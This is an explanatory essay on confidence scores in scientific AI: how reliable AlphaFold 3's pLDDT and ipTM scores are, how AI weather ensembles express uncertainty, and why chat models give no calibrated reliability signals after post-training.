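Protein engineers often want to know whether a changed sequence will still fold. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, tested AlphaFold 3 on sequences they had deliberately changed to disrupt folding. They started with 200 proteins published after the program's training cut-off, half of them single chains and half complexes. They replaced 5, 10, 20, 40 and then 70% of the residues in each, choosing disruptive swaps such as a large water-attracting residue for a small water-repelling one. They concentrated the changes near the middle of the sequence, which is more likely to form the protein's core. They then compared each prediction with AlphaFold 3's prediction for the original sequence, counting a TM-score of 0.5 or more as the same fold.

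With 40% of their residues replaced, single chains still kept the same predicted fold on average, as did more than 40% of the complexes. Predicted interfaces were more sensitive, and about half no longer matched the original with 20% replaced. AlphaFold 3 orders its candidate structures by a ranking score, which combines ipTM with a similar score for the whole structure and a penalty for overlapping atoms. The mean ranking score fell slowly, from 0.73 with 5% of residues replaced to 0.62 with 20%, still above the usual cut-off of 0.6 for a confident prediction. It reached the low-confidence range only at 40%.

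Feldman and colleagues repeated the test on 15 fold-switching proteins, with mutations aimed at residues or regions that earlier experiments had linked to the switch. The predictions hardly changed. Up to the 40% mutation level, their average TM-score against the original prediction was 0.63, and the ranking scores stayed high.

Nobody made the mutant proteins in a laboratory, so the study measures how little the predictions changed, not how often they were wrong. Some lightly mutated proteins may well keep their shape, but it is much harder to believe that most would keep it after 40% of their residues were changed to disrupt it. The predictions may have changed so little because the alignment still supplies natural relatives of the original protein, which could outweigh the changes in the sequence itself. Results from ESMFold, which uses a single sequence and no alignment, fit this explanation.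 Its predictions for single chains changed sharply between 20 and 40% mutation, although it is less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on ordinary proteins.

The ranking scores tended to fall as the percentage of mutated residues rose, with a correlation of −0.56. An engineer can therefore get some warning of the damage by comparing a mutant's score with the original's. Checking only whether the mutant scores above 0.6 delays that warning until many residues have been mutated.

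Feldman and colleagues conclude more broadly that AlphaFold 3's confidence partly reflects how familiar a structure is. For single chains, the ranking score correlated at 0.39 with the similarity between the protein's structure and the closest one available before the training cut-off. That correlation alone is not a fault, because a good confidence score should be higher for familiar shapes if the program predicts them more accurately.

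AlphaFold 3 ranked the best of its five candidate structures first only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. When it chose wrongly, its choice scored on average only 0.01 below the best candidate in TM-score, which suggests that the candidates usually differed very little. In the worst cases, though, the gap was more than 0.40 on the 0-to-1 DockQ scale for interfaces. The ranking score was much better at comparing predictions for different proteins, where its correlation with actual accuracy was 0.59 for single chains and 0.72 for complexes.

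### Binding strength and binding partners

ipTM looks like a convenient way for a drug developer to rank a thousand variants of an antibody by how tightly they bind their target. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Computational Models for Antibody–Antigen Binding Affinity*, collected 216,560 laboratory measurements from 16 experiments, each of which tested many variants of one antibody against one target. For each experiment, they calculated the rank correlation between score and measured binding, which is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

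| Program | Interface ipTM | pLDDT at the interface |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Boltz-2 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| ESMFold2 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Individual results varied widely around these averages. The correlation for Boltz-2's ipTM reached 0.71 for one influenza antibody, while AlphaFold 3's fell to −0.53 in the smallest experiment, which had 67 variants. A developer could not know in advance how well the score would work for a new antibody. The task is also hard for other methods. ProteinMPNN, which rates how well a sequence suits a given structure, was the best of the 20 that Zhao and colleagues compared, and its average correlation was only 0.29.

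The weak results make sense because ipTM estimates how accurately the molecules are positioned relative to each other, not how strongly they bind. A mutation can weaken an antibody's binding a hundredfold without changing its position, in which case a high ipTM is still correct. Similarly, Gao, He and colleagues (2025), in *CONFIDE*, found a correlation of only 0.03 between pLDDT and the change in binding strength for mutations that make the protein BTK resistant to the drug fenebrutinib. Boltz-2's developers gave the program a separate component for binding strength.

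Interface scores are better at predicting whether two proteins touch at all, which is closer to what they measure. In *Experimental assessment of AI-based interactome mapping*, Lambourne, Yadav and colleagues (2026) tested 1,505 pairs of yeast proteins that an earlier study, using AlphaFold and a similar program, RoseTTAFold, had predicted to interact. Their test produces a signal in living yeast cells when two proteins come into contact. It detects only 22% of a set of well-established interactions, so they judged the predictions against that rate. Pairs with higher confidence passed more often, and those with a contact probability above 0.95 passed about as often as the established interactions.

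However, most of the high-confidence pairs were already known. Only 30 of the 969 above that threshold had never appeared in an earlier dataset. By contrast, 1,382 of the 1,880 pairs that the same team found in a laboratory screen were new. In a larger set of predictions for human proteins, new pairs, which offer biologists the most to discover, were disproportionately likely to fail the confidence thresholds.

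Lambourne and colleagues also checked for false alarms by giving the programs random pairs of yeast proteins. AlphaFold 3 gave several of these pairs high confidence scores, which made it worse than AlphaFold 2 at identifying real interactions when few false alarms were allowed. But AlphaFold 2 produced a confident structure for only 237 (14%) of the 1,637 laboratory-screen pairs that had no earlier structural model. Pairs from the screen had held up in two other kinds of test about as well as interactions from the literature, so a low interface score is weak evidence that two proteins do not bind.

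### Low scores and invented structure

A low pLDDT can likewise hide a good prediction. Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, examined human proteins and found three main patterns below a score of 70:

- **Barbed wire** consists of wide loops that touch nothing else and have impossible bond geometry. The coordinates are meaningless, but the pattern often coincides with real disorder.
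- **Pseudostructure** looks like isolated, badly formed helices and strands. It is easy to mistake for real structure, and it also tends to occur in disordered regions.
- **Near-predictive** regions are packed together like a normal protein and have plausible geometry. Some are almost correct.

Near-predictive regions can be accurate despite their low scores. AlphaFold 2 gave low scores to much of one part of eukaryotic translation initiation factor 3, a human complex that helps cells start making proteins, and very low scores to much of another. Both predictions still closely match a structure determined by electron microscopy. A biologist who deleted everything scoring below 70 would have lost a usable model. A cut-off of 50 would remove most of the barbed wire but leave a good deal of pseudostructure, so Williams and colleagues wrote a program that checks packing and geometry as well as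 the score.

No one knows how often near-predictive regions are right. Williams and colleagues found 551 human predictions with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues, but only 35 had an experimental structure that covered much of the low-scoring part. Near-predictive regions are also relatively common where a protein becomes ordered only when it binds a partner. The predicted shape there may be right only when the protein is bound.

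AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts neat structure in regions that are disordered. According to Abramson and colleagues, this false structure usually gets very low confidence scores, so it mainly misleads users who look at the shape without checking the scores.

AlphaFold 2 also invented structures, and its confidence scores were less reliable for them. *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) describes two recurrent kinds, implausible helices 100 to 300 residues long and coils of strands called beta solenoids. Both often score above 70. Disordered regions have no fixed experimental structure to compare with, so the confidence head had few training examples showing that a well-formed helix there was wrong.

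### How far the local-accuracy defence goes

Defenders of these scores can reply that pLDDT estimates only local accuracy, as EMBL-EBI's guidance and Sarti and Cazals both stress, and that many of the failures come from users judging things the scores don't measure. This defence holds fully for binding strength, which neither pLDDT nor ipTM estimates. Even an ipTM recalibrated to give the chance that two proteins bind would not show how tightly they bind.

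The defence also applies to pLDDT for cereblon, whose domains could each have the right shape even if their arrangement is wrong. It does not apply to PAE, which is designed to estimate errors in that arrangement. AlphaFold learned to predict PAE from deposited structures too, so a low value cannot rule out a second arrangement that the protein adopts under other conditions.

Fold switchers are a harder case because the switching region changes its local structure. If a confident model matches neither known fold there, its local accuracy is poor by any available measure. Invented helices that score above 70 also have poor local accuracy. Nobody has done the experiments to show whether the sabotaged sequences still fold. If the mutant proteins unfold, high scores for their old shapes are wrong even as statements about local accuracy.

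Near-predictive regions show the opposite error, an underestimate of local accuracy, which can occur even when the scores are calibrated on average.

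## How weather models express uncertainty through ensembles

Weather forecasters can estimate the probability of an event at every place and hour by running the forecast many times, with small differences between runs, and counting how often the event occurs. This doesn't require training a network to predict its own errors. The set of runs is an ensemble, and each run is a member. Suppose 15 of 50 members have a temperature below 0 °C at 6 a.m. tomorrow at the grid point nearest an orchard. The orchard's chance of frost at that hour is 15/50, or 30%. The same count might give 44% at the next grid point, and 4% three hours later.

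The same 50 runs can also give the chance of a hard frost, a gale or a dry afternoon. But the probabilities come in steps of 2%, and an event that occurs in none of the runs gets a probability of zero, even if its true chance is 1%. The probabilities are also reliable only if the differences between the runs reflect the real uncertainty in the forecast.

### How the members come to differ

Weather forecasts go wrong because nobody knows the current state of the atmosphere exactly and no model reproduces its behaviour exactly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) represents both sources of error in its physics-based ensemble, ENS. The forecasts in ENS start from slightly different states, and random perturbations alter the model as it runs (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS-CRPS*). Small differences grow faster in some weather patterns than in others, so the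 forecasts stay close together in settled weather and spread apart when a storm is developing.

The first AI weather models produced single forecasts. Their developers trained them to minimize mean squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm might pass north or south of a city, the average is a weak smear across both tracks. Running such a model from varied starting states does not fix this. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) did so with GraphCast, a leading single-forecast model, and the resulting ensemble was consistently overconfident. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) notes that simple random noise only crudely approximates the uncertainty about the starting state, though it can help when no purpose-built ensemble is available.

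GenCast, which Google DeepMind built as an ensemble model from the start, uses diffusion, the technique that AlphaFold 3 uses to place atoms. It makes one member like this:

1. Take the state of the global atmosphere now and 12 hours ago.
2. Draw a field of random noise covering the globe.
3. Pass the noise and the two states through a network repeatedly, refining the noise a little each time, until it becomes a plausible change in the weather over the next 12 hours.
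4. Add that change to the current state.
5. Repeat from the new state with fresh noise. Thirty rounds make a 15-day forecast.

Price and colleagues trained GenCast on 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. GenCast generates each ensemble member from different random noise, and they also varied the starting states. Each member looks as sharp as a real weather map. Seven days before Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan in 2019, the members' predicted tracks varied widely, but a day before landfall they had converged on a narrow band.

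Google DeepMind's later model, FGN, perturbs the network itself. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes how FGN draws 32 random numbers at each six-hour step and uses them to adjust layers throughout the network, so that each ensemble member comes from a slightly different network. The ensemble also combines equal numbers of members from four separately trained networks. The random numbers are meant to represent chance, and the differences between the four networks are meant to represent missing knowledge. Because FGN needs only one pass per step, it produces a 15-day forecast in just under a minute, eight times faster than GenCast.

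### Scoring a whole set of forecasts

FGN's developers trained it on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a set of forecasts with the single outcome that followed:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are two members drawn independently at random, and E means the average. The first term is the average distance from the members to the outcome. The second term lowers the score for spread by subtracting half the average distance between members. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same units as the forecast.

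Suppose three members forecast 18, 20 and 22 °C, and the actual temperature is 21 °C. Their distances from the outcome, 3, 1 and 1, average 1.67. There are nine ways to draw X and X′, including drawing the same member twice, and the distances between X and X′ average 1.78. The CRPS is 1.67 minus half of 1.78, or about 0.78. A tighter set of 19.9, 20 and 20.1 has an average distance to the outcome of 1 and almost no spread, so it scores about 0.96. A single forecast of 20 scores 1, its absolute error.

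All three forecasts have the same average, and the widest set scores best because its spread better reflects the error. If the outcome had been exactly 20 °C, the widest set would have scored worst, at 0.44 against 0.02 for the tight set and 0 for the single forecast. CRPS is a strictly proper score, so over many forecasts a forecaster does best by matching the spread to the real uncertainty. For any temperature, an ensemble gives a probability that the outcome will be at or below it. Adding up the Brier scores of these probabilities across all temperatures gives the CRPS.

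The basic formula penalizes small ensembles, because drawing the same member twice always gives a distance of zero. A "fair" version leaves those draws out. Alet and colleagues trained FGN on the fair version with just two members at a time. The score is then zero if the outcome lies between the two members, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. The network can't keep its score low by scattering its members widely, because it draws them independently and both will often land on the same side of the outcome. But if one member matches the outcome exactly, the score is zero wherever the other one lies. Lang and colleagues closed this loophole in ECMWF's own AI ensemble, AIFS-CRPS, by mixing 5% of the basic score into the fair one.

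A more serious limitation is that developers usually calculate CRPS separately at each grid point. An ensemble can then score well at every point even if its members are weather maps that could never occur. For NVIDIA's *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) added a second penalty that compares patterns at different spatial scales. FGN has no such penalty, yet its regional averages scored 8.7% better than GenCast's. Alet and colleagues suspect that this is because FGN varies its 87 million output values using only 32 random numbers, so the easiest way to get each location right is to vary whole weather patterns. The same constraint may cause the faint honeycomb patterns in some of FGN's humidity forecasts.

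GenCast beat ENS on CRPS in 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). FGN then beat GenCast on CRPS in 99.9% of combinations, by an average of 6.5%.

### Checking the spread

CRPS mixes accuracy and calibration, so forecasters also check the spread directly. The spread–skill ratio divides the typical distance of members from the ensemble average by the typical error of that average. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) explains why the ratio should be 1. In a perfect ensemble, the outcome behaves like one more member, so the average should be as far from the outcome as from a randomly chosen member, after a small correction for ensemble size. If members typically lie 1.5 °C from the average but the average is typically 2 °C off, the ratio is 0.75 and the ensemble is underdispersed, or overconfident.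 A ratio above 1 means it is overdispersed.

A rank histogram shows where outcomes fall among the ensemble members. Sorting fifty members from coldest to warmest creates 51 positions where the outcome can fall, including below the coldest and above the warmest. In a good ensemble, each position contains about 2% of outcomes, so the histogram is flat. A ∪ shape means too many outcomes fall near or beyond the extremes, so the ensemble is underdispersed. A ∩ shape means too many fall in the middle.

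Neither check measures discrimination. In a stable climate, 50 temperatures drawn from past years' records for the same date would pass both, just as a forecaster can get a perfect ECE by always stating the overall success rate. If an ensemble is too wide in the tropics and too narrow elsewhere, these errors can also cancel in the ratio.

Several recent models come close to the ideal. Two of them aim to produce ensembles with less computation: Astra (Choi and Hong, 2026, *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution*) and Sonny-ENS (Cheon, 2026, *Sonny-ENS*). A third, from *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026), adds randomness to Aardvark, a model that forecasts directly from raw observations.

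| Ensemble | Spread compared with error | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast | Ratio usually close to 1 | Price and colleagues |
| FGN | Ratio close to 1 at all lead times | Alet and colleagues |
| FourCastNet 3 | Slightly overdispersed for the first 24 hours, then underdispersed, then nearly flat | Bonev and colleagues |
| Astra | 0.90 at day 1, rising to 1.00 at day 15 | Choi and Hong |
| Sonny-ENS | 0.99 on average over days 1 to 10 | Cheon |
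| Aardvark ensemble | 1.03 at day 1, falling to 0.93 at day 10 | Almeida and colleagues |

These figures cover different variables and years, so they can't be used to rank the models. The results for ENS depend heavily on such choices. Almeida and colleagues found it overdispersed at day 1, with a ratio of 1.24 averaged over six variables. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, looked only at temperature near the ground over land and found it underdispersed, with a ratio of 0.65 to 0.7 at short lead times. The second result is more relevant to an orchard owner worried about frost.

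### What all the members share

An ensemble cannot represent uncertainty about anything that is identical in every member. In Sonny-ENS and Astra, all members start from the same ERA5 states. This has little effect on their scores in the usual tests, because ERA5 is also used as the truth there, so every forecast starts from a state that counts as correct. Price and colleagues point out that scoring against a single reconstruction favours ensembles with too little spread at short lead times. Just after the start, an ensemble would score best if every member had exactly the same state.

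ERA5 is not available in real time, so working forecasts must start from a different estimate. When Cheon started Sonny-ENS from ECMWF's operational estimate, its CRPS at day 1 was 8.8 to 13.9% worse. The gap fell below 1.5% after day 10, when other errors dominated. Part of the day-1 gap comes from systematic differences between the two datasets. But any error in the shared starting state adds to the ensemble's error without adding to its spread, so the 0.99 ratio probably overstates how well Sonny-ENS's spread would match its error in the first few days of everyday forecasts.

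Almeida and colleagues measured how much of the spread came from the starting state. They generated seven versions of it from the same observations and ran seven forecasts from each. Differences between the seven groups reflect the starting state, and differences within a group reflect the forecasting network. Their figures imply that the starting state supplied about an eighth of the variance at day 1 and about a twentieth by day 10. The spread at the start was only 0.60 of the error, so these shares are probably too low. The ratio reached 1.03 a day later because randomness in the forecasting network added the missing spread. The total was then about right, but the split could mislead someone deciding whether to invest in more observations or a better network.

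The sea surface caused a similar problem in seasonal forecasts. Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2025), in *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, ran 20-member GenCast forecasts from 1 November to the end of February for the years 2004 to 2024. GenCast's developers designed it for 15-day forecasts, and it cannot simulate how the ocean changes over a winter. In one set of runs, Antonio and colleagues therefore kept the sea surface temperature's departure from normal fixed at its 1 November value all winter. In another, they supplied the observed sea surface temperatures.

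They then checked the forecast probability that a location's winter would not be among the coldest third. With the fixed departures, GenCast was overconfident, especially when it gave low probabilities. With the real sea temperatures, its probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies, and did so better than those of SEAS5, ECMWF's physics-based seasonal system. In both sets of runs, all 20 members shared the same sea temperatures, but in the second set those temperatures were correct. No forecaster could have known them in November, so the second set helps identify the source of the overconfidence but isn't a usable forecast. A working system would need to give its members different plausible sea temperatures.

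### Record-breaking heat

AI models learn from past weather, so record-breaking heat is a natural test for them. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI models underestimated records more than ECMWF's physics model did. But they tested single forecasts, which estimate the average outcome. If 38, 40 and 42 °C are equally likely and the record is 41 °C, a correct forecast of the average is 40 °C, below the record. An ensemble can show the one-in-three chance of breaking it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to single forecasts from both kinds of model and found the AI forecasts more informative about extremes in most settings.

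Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles directly, using 2022 forecasts of temperature over land up to five days ahead. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen are the operational versions of FGN and GenCast. The last two columns are for forecasts three days ahead.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Observed records per forecast record | Brier score improvement on ENS |
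|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| ENS, statistically corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | About 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

Even a perfect ensemble would miss more than 2% of records in this way, because records are by definition unusually high outcomes, so the comparison between systems is more informative. The corrected version of ENS missed as few records as the AI ensembles, but partly because it forecast too many of them, while the AI ensembles forecast about the right number.

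The AI ensembles' advantage over ENS depends partly on which data the forecasts are judged against. The table uses ECMWF's operational estimates, which contain 795,818 record cases for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. When judged against ERA5, ENS had a better Brier score for records three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where the AI ensembles again had better Brier scores. But 50 to 52% of station records were still hotter than every member of the AI ensemble, and 62 to 63% were hotter than every member of ENS. An AI ensemble with no member above the old record is therefore only weak evidence that a station won't break it.

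In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles on a coarser grid. Even judged against ERA5, the AI ensembles beat ENS on heat and cold records at almost every lead time. Their advantage was larger for heat records broken by a wider margin, but smaller for more extreme wind records. Van Velthoven and colleagues attribute part of the heat result to ENS forecasting too many extreme records, whereas Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few. The two studies used different grids, baselines and reference data, so it is unclear which way ENS errs, but the AI ensembles did better on heat in both.

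### Compared with a learned error score

A learned error score such as AlphaFold's pLDDT estimates how accurate each part of one prediction is. An ensemble shows what else might happen, and which outcomes might happen together. For example, if 20 of 50 ensemble members are calm at each of two wind farms, each farm has an estimated 40% chance of a calm day. The estimated chance that both farms stop at once is 40% if the same 20 members are calm at both, but zero if no member is calm at both. Separate scores for the two farms would be identical in either case, but a grid operator would need far more backup power in the first. Price and colleagues tested GenCast on this kind of problem by adding up simulated wind power across groups of farms. GenCast's CRPS for the totals was about 20% better than that of ENS up to two days ahead.

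The disadvantage of ensembles is that each member requires another full run of the model. Sampling a language model several times also requires a full run for each extra answer, while a confidence head adds only a small calculation to a single run. However, AI has greatly reduced the computation that ensembles need. Bonev and colleagues estimate that a single 15-day physics-based forecast takes about an hour on 96 processors. Astra produces 50 members in 34 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

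Weather forecasters can also check their probabilities much sooner. They can check tomorrow's forecast tomorrow, at more than a million points on a global grid of GenCast's resolution, while tests of pLDDT have to wait for laboratories to solve new structures. The grid points provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests, because one heatwave can cover thousands of them for a week. But the weather data include every kind of weather that occurs, whereas laboratories choose which proteins to study.

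## Why chat models do not mark which parts of an answer are reliable

A language model calculates a probability for every token it writes, so in a sense it already scores each part of its output, as AlphaFold does. But chatbot users get only the text, and developers who build products on the leading models have been losing access to these probabilities.

### What developers can get in late 2026

Developers send text to a model and get its reply through an application programming interface (API). Some APIs can also return token probabilities, usually as logarithms called logprobs. A logprob of −0.105 means a probability of 90%.

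OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the logprob settings, which request token probabilities, whenever the model reasons before answering. Developers cannot switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models in the guide, so neither gives token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can provide them, but only with reasoning off.

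Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the API ignores requests for logprobs made this way and always leaves the logprobs field in its reply empty.

Google gave developers access to Gemini's token probabilities and then withdrew it. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Gemini models on Google's cloud platform would return the probabilities of each chosen token and its main alternatives, known as logprobs. A developer later complained in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 and then stopped. When J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a bug, the reply was that the models were working as intended and that logprobs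 "are no longer returned for 3.X models". Google's guide to moving to Gemini 4 does not make clear whether logprobs have returned, but it tells developers to stop requesting several candidate answers at once, which was a convenient way to check whether a model's answers agreed.

Some developers had been using these token probabilities as confidence scores. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one developer describes using them to judge answers drawn from retrieved documents, and having to give them up after switching to GPT-5 mini. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose files are free to download, can still read its token probabilities. But each one applies to a word or part of a word, so the developer has to convert the probabilities into a score for a sentence or claim.

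### Citations, cautious wording and changing answers

Chatbots do offer other signs of reliability, such as links to sources and words like "probably", but neither is a confidence score. A citation shows where a reader can check a statement, but doesn't estimate how often statements with such citations are right. The source may be wrong, out of date or about a slightly different question, or the chatbot may have misread it. Suppose someone in Glasgow asks what a prescription costs, and the chatbot gives the charge in England, with a link to an official page that lists it. The page is accurate, but the answer is wrong for that user because prescriptions are free in Scotland.

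For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Several models gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and some presented outdated information as current. The models also varied in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. On many questions the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive topics.

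Cautious wording is also a poor measure of reliability, because a developer can change it with one line of instructions. For one Gemini model prone to flattery, Google's guide suggests an instruction to "avoid overconfident language" and be humble. OpenAI's guide offers a prompt for plainer writing that tells the model to avoid "vague qualifiers". Following these suggestions would change a model's tone, but there is no reason to expect a matching change in how often its facts are right. Even without such instructions, "probably" has no fixed numerical meaning that can be tested against outcomes.

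Someone who asks a question only once also cannot see whether the chatbot would give a different answer tomorrow. Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. But after the ODI, a British data research institute, tested models on questions about UK public services, its research director, Elena Simperl, spoke of "high levels of inconsistency" and called for openness about uncertainty.

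A changed answer is hard to interpret because the model may have retrieved new information. In a separate analysis, Full Fact compared chatbot answers before and after it published its fact checks. Before one fact check, xAI's chatbot Grok attributed an invented quotation to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Afterward, its answer left out the quotation but wrongly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor. On another question, about AI-generated images of Earth, Grok and one Gemini model gave corrected answers, while two other Gemini models stayed wrong. Readers therefore can't assume that a stable answer is correct, though disagreement between repeated answers can still be a useful warning.

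### What a token probability measures

Imagine a small language model that has five possible replies when someone asks for the capital of Australia.

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Canberra. | 35% |
| The capital is Canberra. | 25% |
| It's Canberra, not Sydney. | 10% |
| Sydney. | 20% |
| It's Sydney, in New South Wales. | 10% |

The model gives the correct answer, Canberra, 70% of the time, but no single reply has a probability above 35%, because that answer is split among three wordings. Longer replies have even lower probabilities, because the probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities. A twelve-token sentence in which each token has a probability of 90% has a probability of only 28%, even if every alternative wording means the same thing.

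The probability of the word "Canberra" also depends on the text before it. It is 35% at the start of the reply and 50% after "It's". After "The capital is", it is 100%, because every reply in the table that starts this way ends with Canberra. A developer who looked up the word's probability could therefore find any of these three values for the same claim, and none of them is 70%.

An error can make later tokens more predictable. Once the model has written "It's Sydney, in", it gives "New South Wales" a probability of 100%. That is the right state for Sydney, but the answer is still wrong. An interface that coloured each word by its token probability would make the end of that reply look completely reliable.

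Reasoning makes this problem worse. A reasoning model writes out its working before the reply the user sees. If the working settles on Canberra, the model will almost certainly write "Canberra" in the reply, even if the options were evenly balanced earlier. Restoring logprobs for the final replies of models like GPT-6 Astra would therefore help less than developers might hope.

Even the 70% is only how often the model would name Canberra. This may differ greatly from the chance that the claim is true, especially for a common misconception. Suppose seven in ten passages about human structures visible from the Moon name the Great Wall of China. A model that gives "Great Wall" a probability of 70% in such passages has calibrated token probabilities, because they match the text. But the claim is false, because no human structure is visible to the naked eye from the Moon.

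### Why text prediction tends to produce calibrated probabilities

A base model is a language model before post-training. Its developers train it with the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so the model minimizes its average penalty only by matching the frequencies in the text.

For example, suppose the model can recognize a type of passage in which one of two words always comes next, the first of them 60% of the time. If it assigns that word a probability of 80%, its average penalty is about 0.78. At 60%, the penalty falls to about 0.67, the lowest possible value. Training therefore moves the model towards 60%, even if no one intended to calibrate it. This works only to the extent that the model can distinguish such passages from others, and it does not guarantee calibration on text unlike the training data.

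AlphaFold's confidence head and a base language model are trained with the same score, but the confidence head learns to predict the error in a predicted structure, while the base model learns to predict what someone wrote.

In a multiple-choice exam, the probability of the next token is close to the probability that the answer is right. The text contains a question, four labelled options and the word "Answer", followed by a letter. The text before that letter is fixed, each option can be given in only one way, as its letter, and answer keys are usually correct.

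Early evidence that base models are calibrated relied heavily on multiple-choice questions. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large base models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the answer options. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was also well calibrated before post-training, but clearly less so afterwards.

### How post-training changes the probabilities

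*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests whether this damage comes from post-training itself or from the chat template introduced with it, which marks which parts of the text belong to the user and which to the assistant. The study used two sizes each of the open-weight models Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. It compared the base version of each model with the post-trained version, run with and without the template, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table gives averages over the six models.

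| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Post-training caused most of the worsening in calibration, and the template added a little. The Brier score got worse even though the models answered more questions correctly. ECE rose in all six models, from about twice its original value for the larger Llama to nearly seven times for the smaller Gemma. After post-training, that Gemma model answered 58% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.42, almost exactly what it would have had if it had given every chosen answer a probability of 100%.

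Within each family, the larger model was better calibrated after post-training. All six models are much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, whose developers do not release base versions for comparison, so how much post-training affects calibration in those models is uncertain. Recalibration could restore much of the lost calibration if right answers still get higher probabilities than wrong ones, but neither ECE nor the Brier score alone shows whether they do.

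The way developers reward answers helps explain the shift. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question, and human raters prefer the first 60% of the time. If the model gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%, it matches the raters' preference 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always gives the first, it matches 60% of the time. Training that rewards only the preferred answer therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 100%, although the raters are still divided. Xiao and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, call this "preference collapse". The resulting token probability reflects how likely the model is to give an answer, and no longer estimates how often that answer is right.

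A second explanation is that reward models, the programs that score answers in place of human raters during training, often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues for this finding. Grading that scores a guess above "I don't know" also encourages confident answers. These explanations all describe training that did not reward accurate confidence, so they do not imply that post-training must ruin calibration.

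### More confidence in its "own" answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. For each MMLU question, they presented the four options one at a time, including the wrong ones. Each option appeared once in the assistant's turn, as if the model had chosen it, and once in the user's message.

They measured confidence in three ways. They took the probability of the token "true" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct, had the model state a percentage, and had it choose one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers. The table shows how many percentage points higher the confidence was when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

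| Method | Average of six open models | Range across models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.0 to 31.2 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 1.5 to 35.4 | 11.2 |
| Chosen phrase | 26.8 | 2.5 to 46.1 | 22.2 |

The study's headline figure, up to 26% higher confidence, matches the average for chosen phrases. The difference was almost negligible for the larger Llama when it stated its confidence, but reached 46 points for the larger Qwen. The difference also appeared in mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without listed options, with averages from 7.5 to 19.6 points.

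Only one of the four options can be right, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own answers. When they came from the user, the total was lower but still far too high, at 135% to 243%.

Chatbots' known tendency to agree with their users would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is right. But the two prompts also differed slightly in wording. For percentages, one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the answer's position in the conversation may not explain the whole difference.

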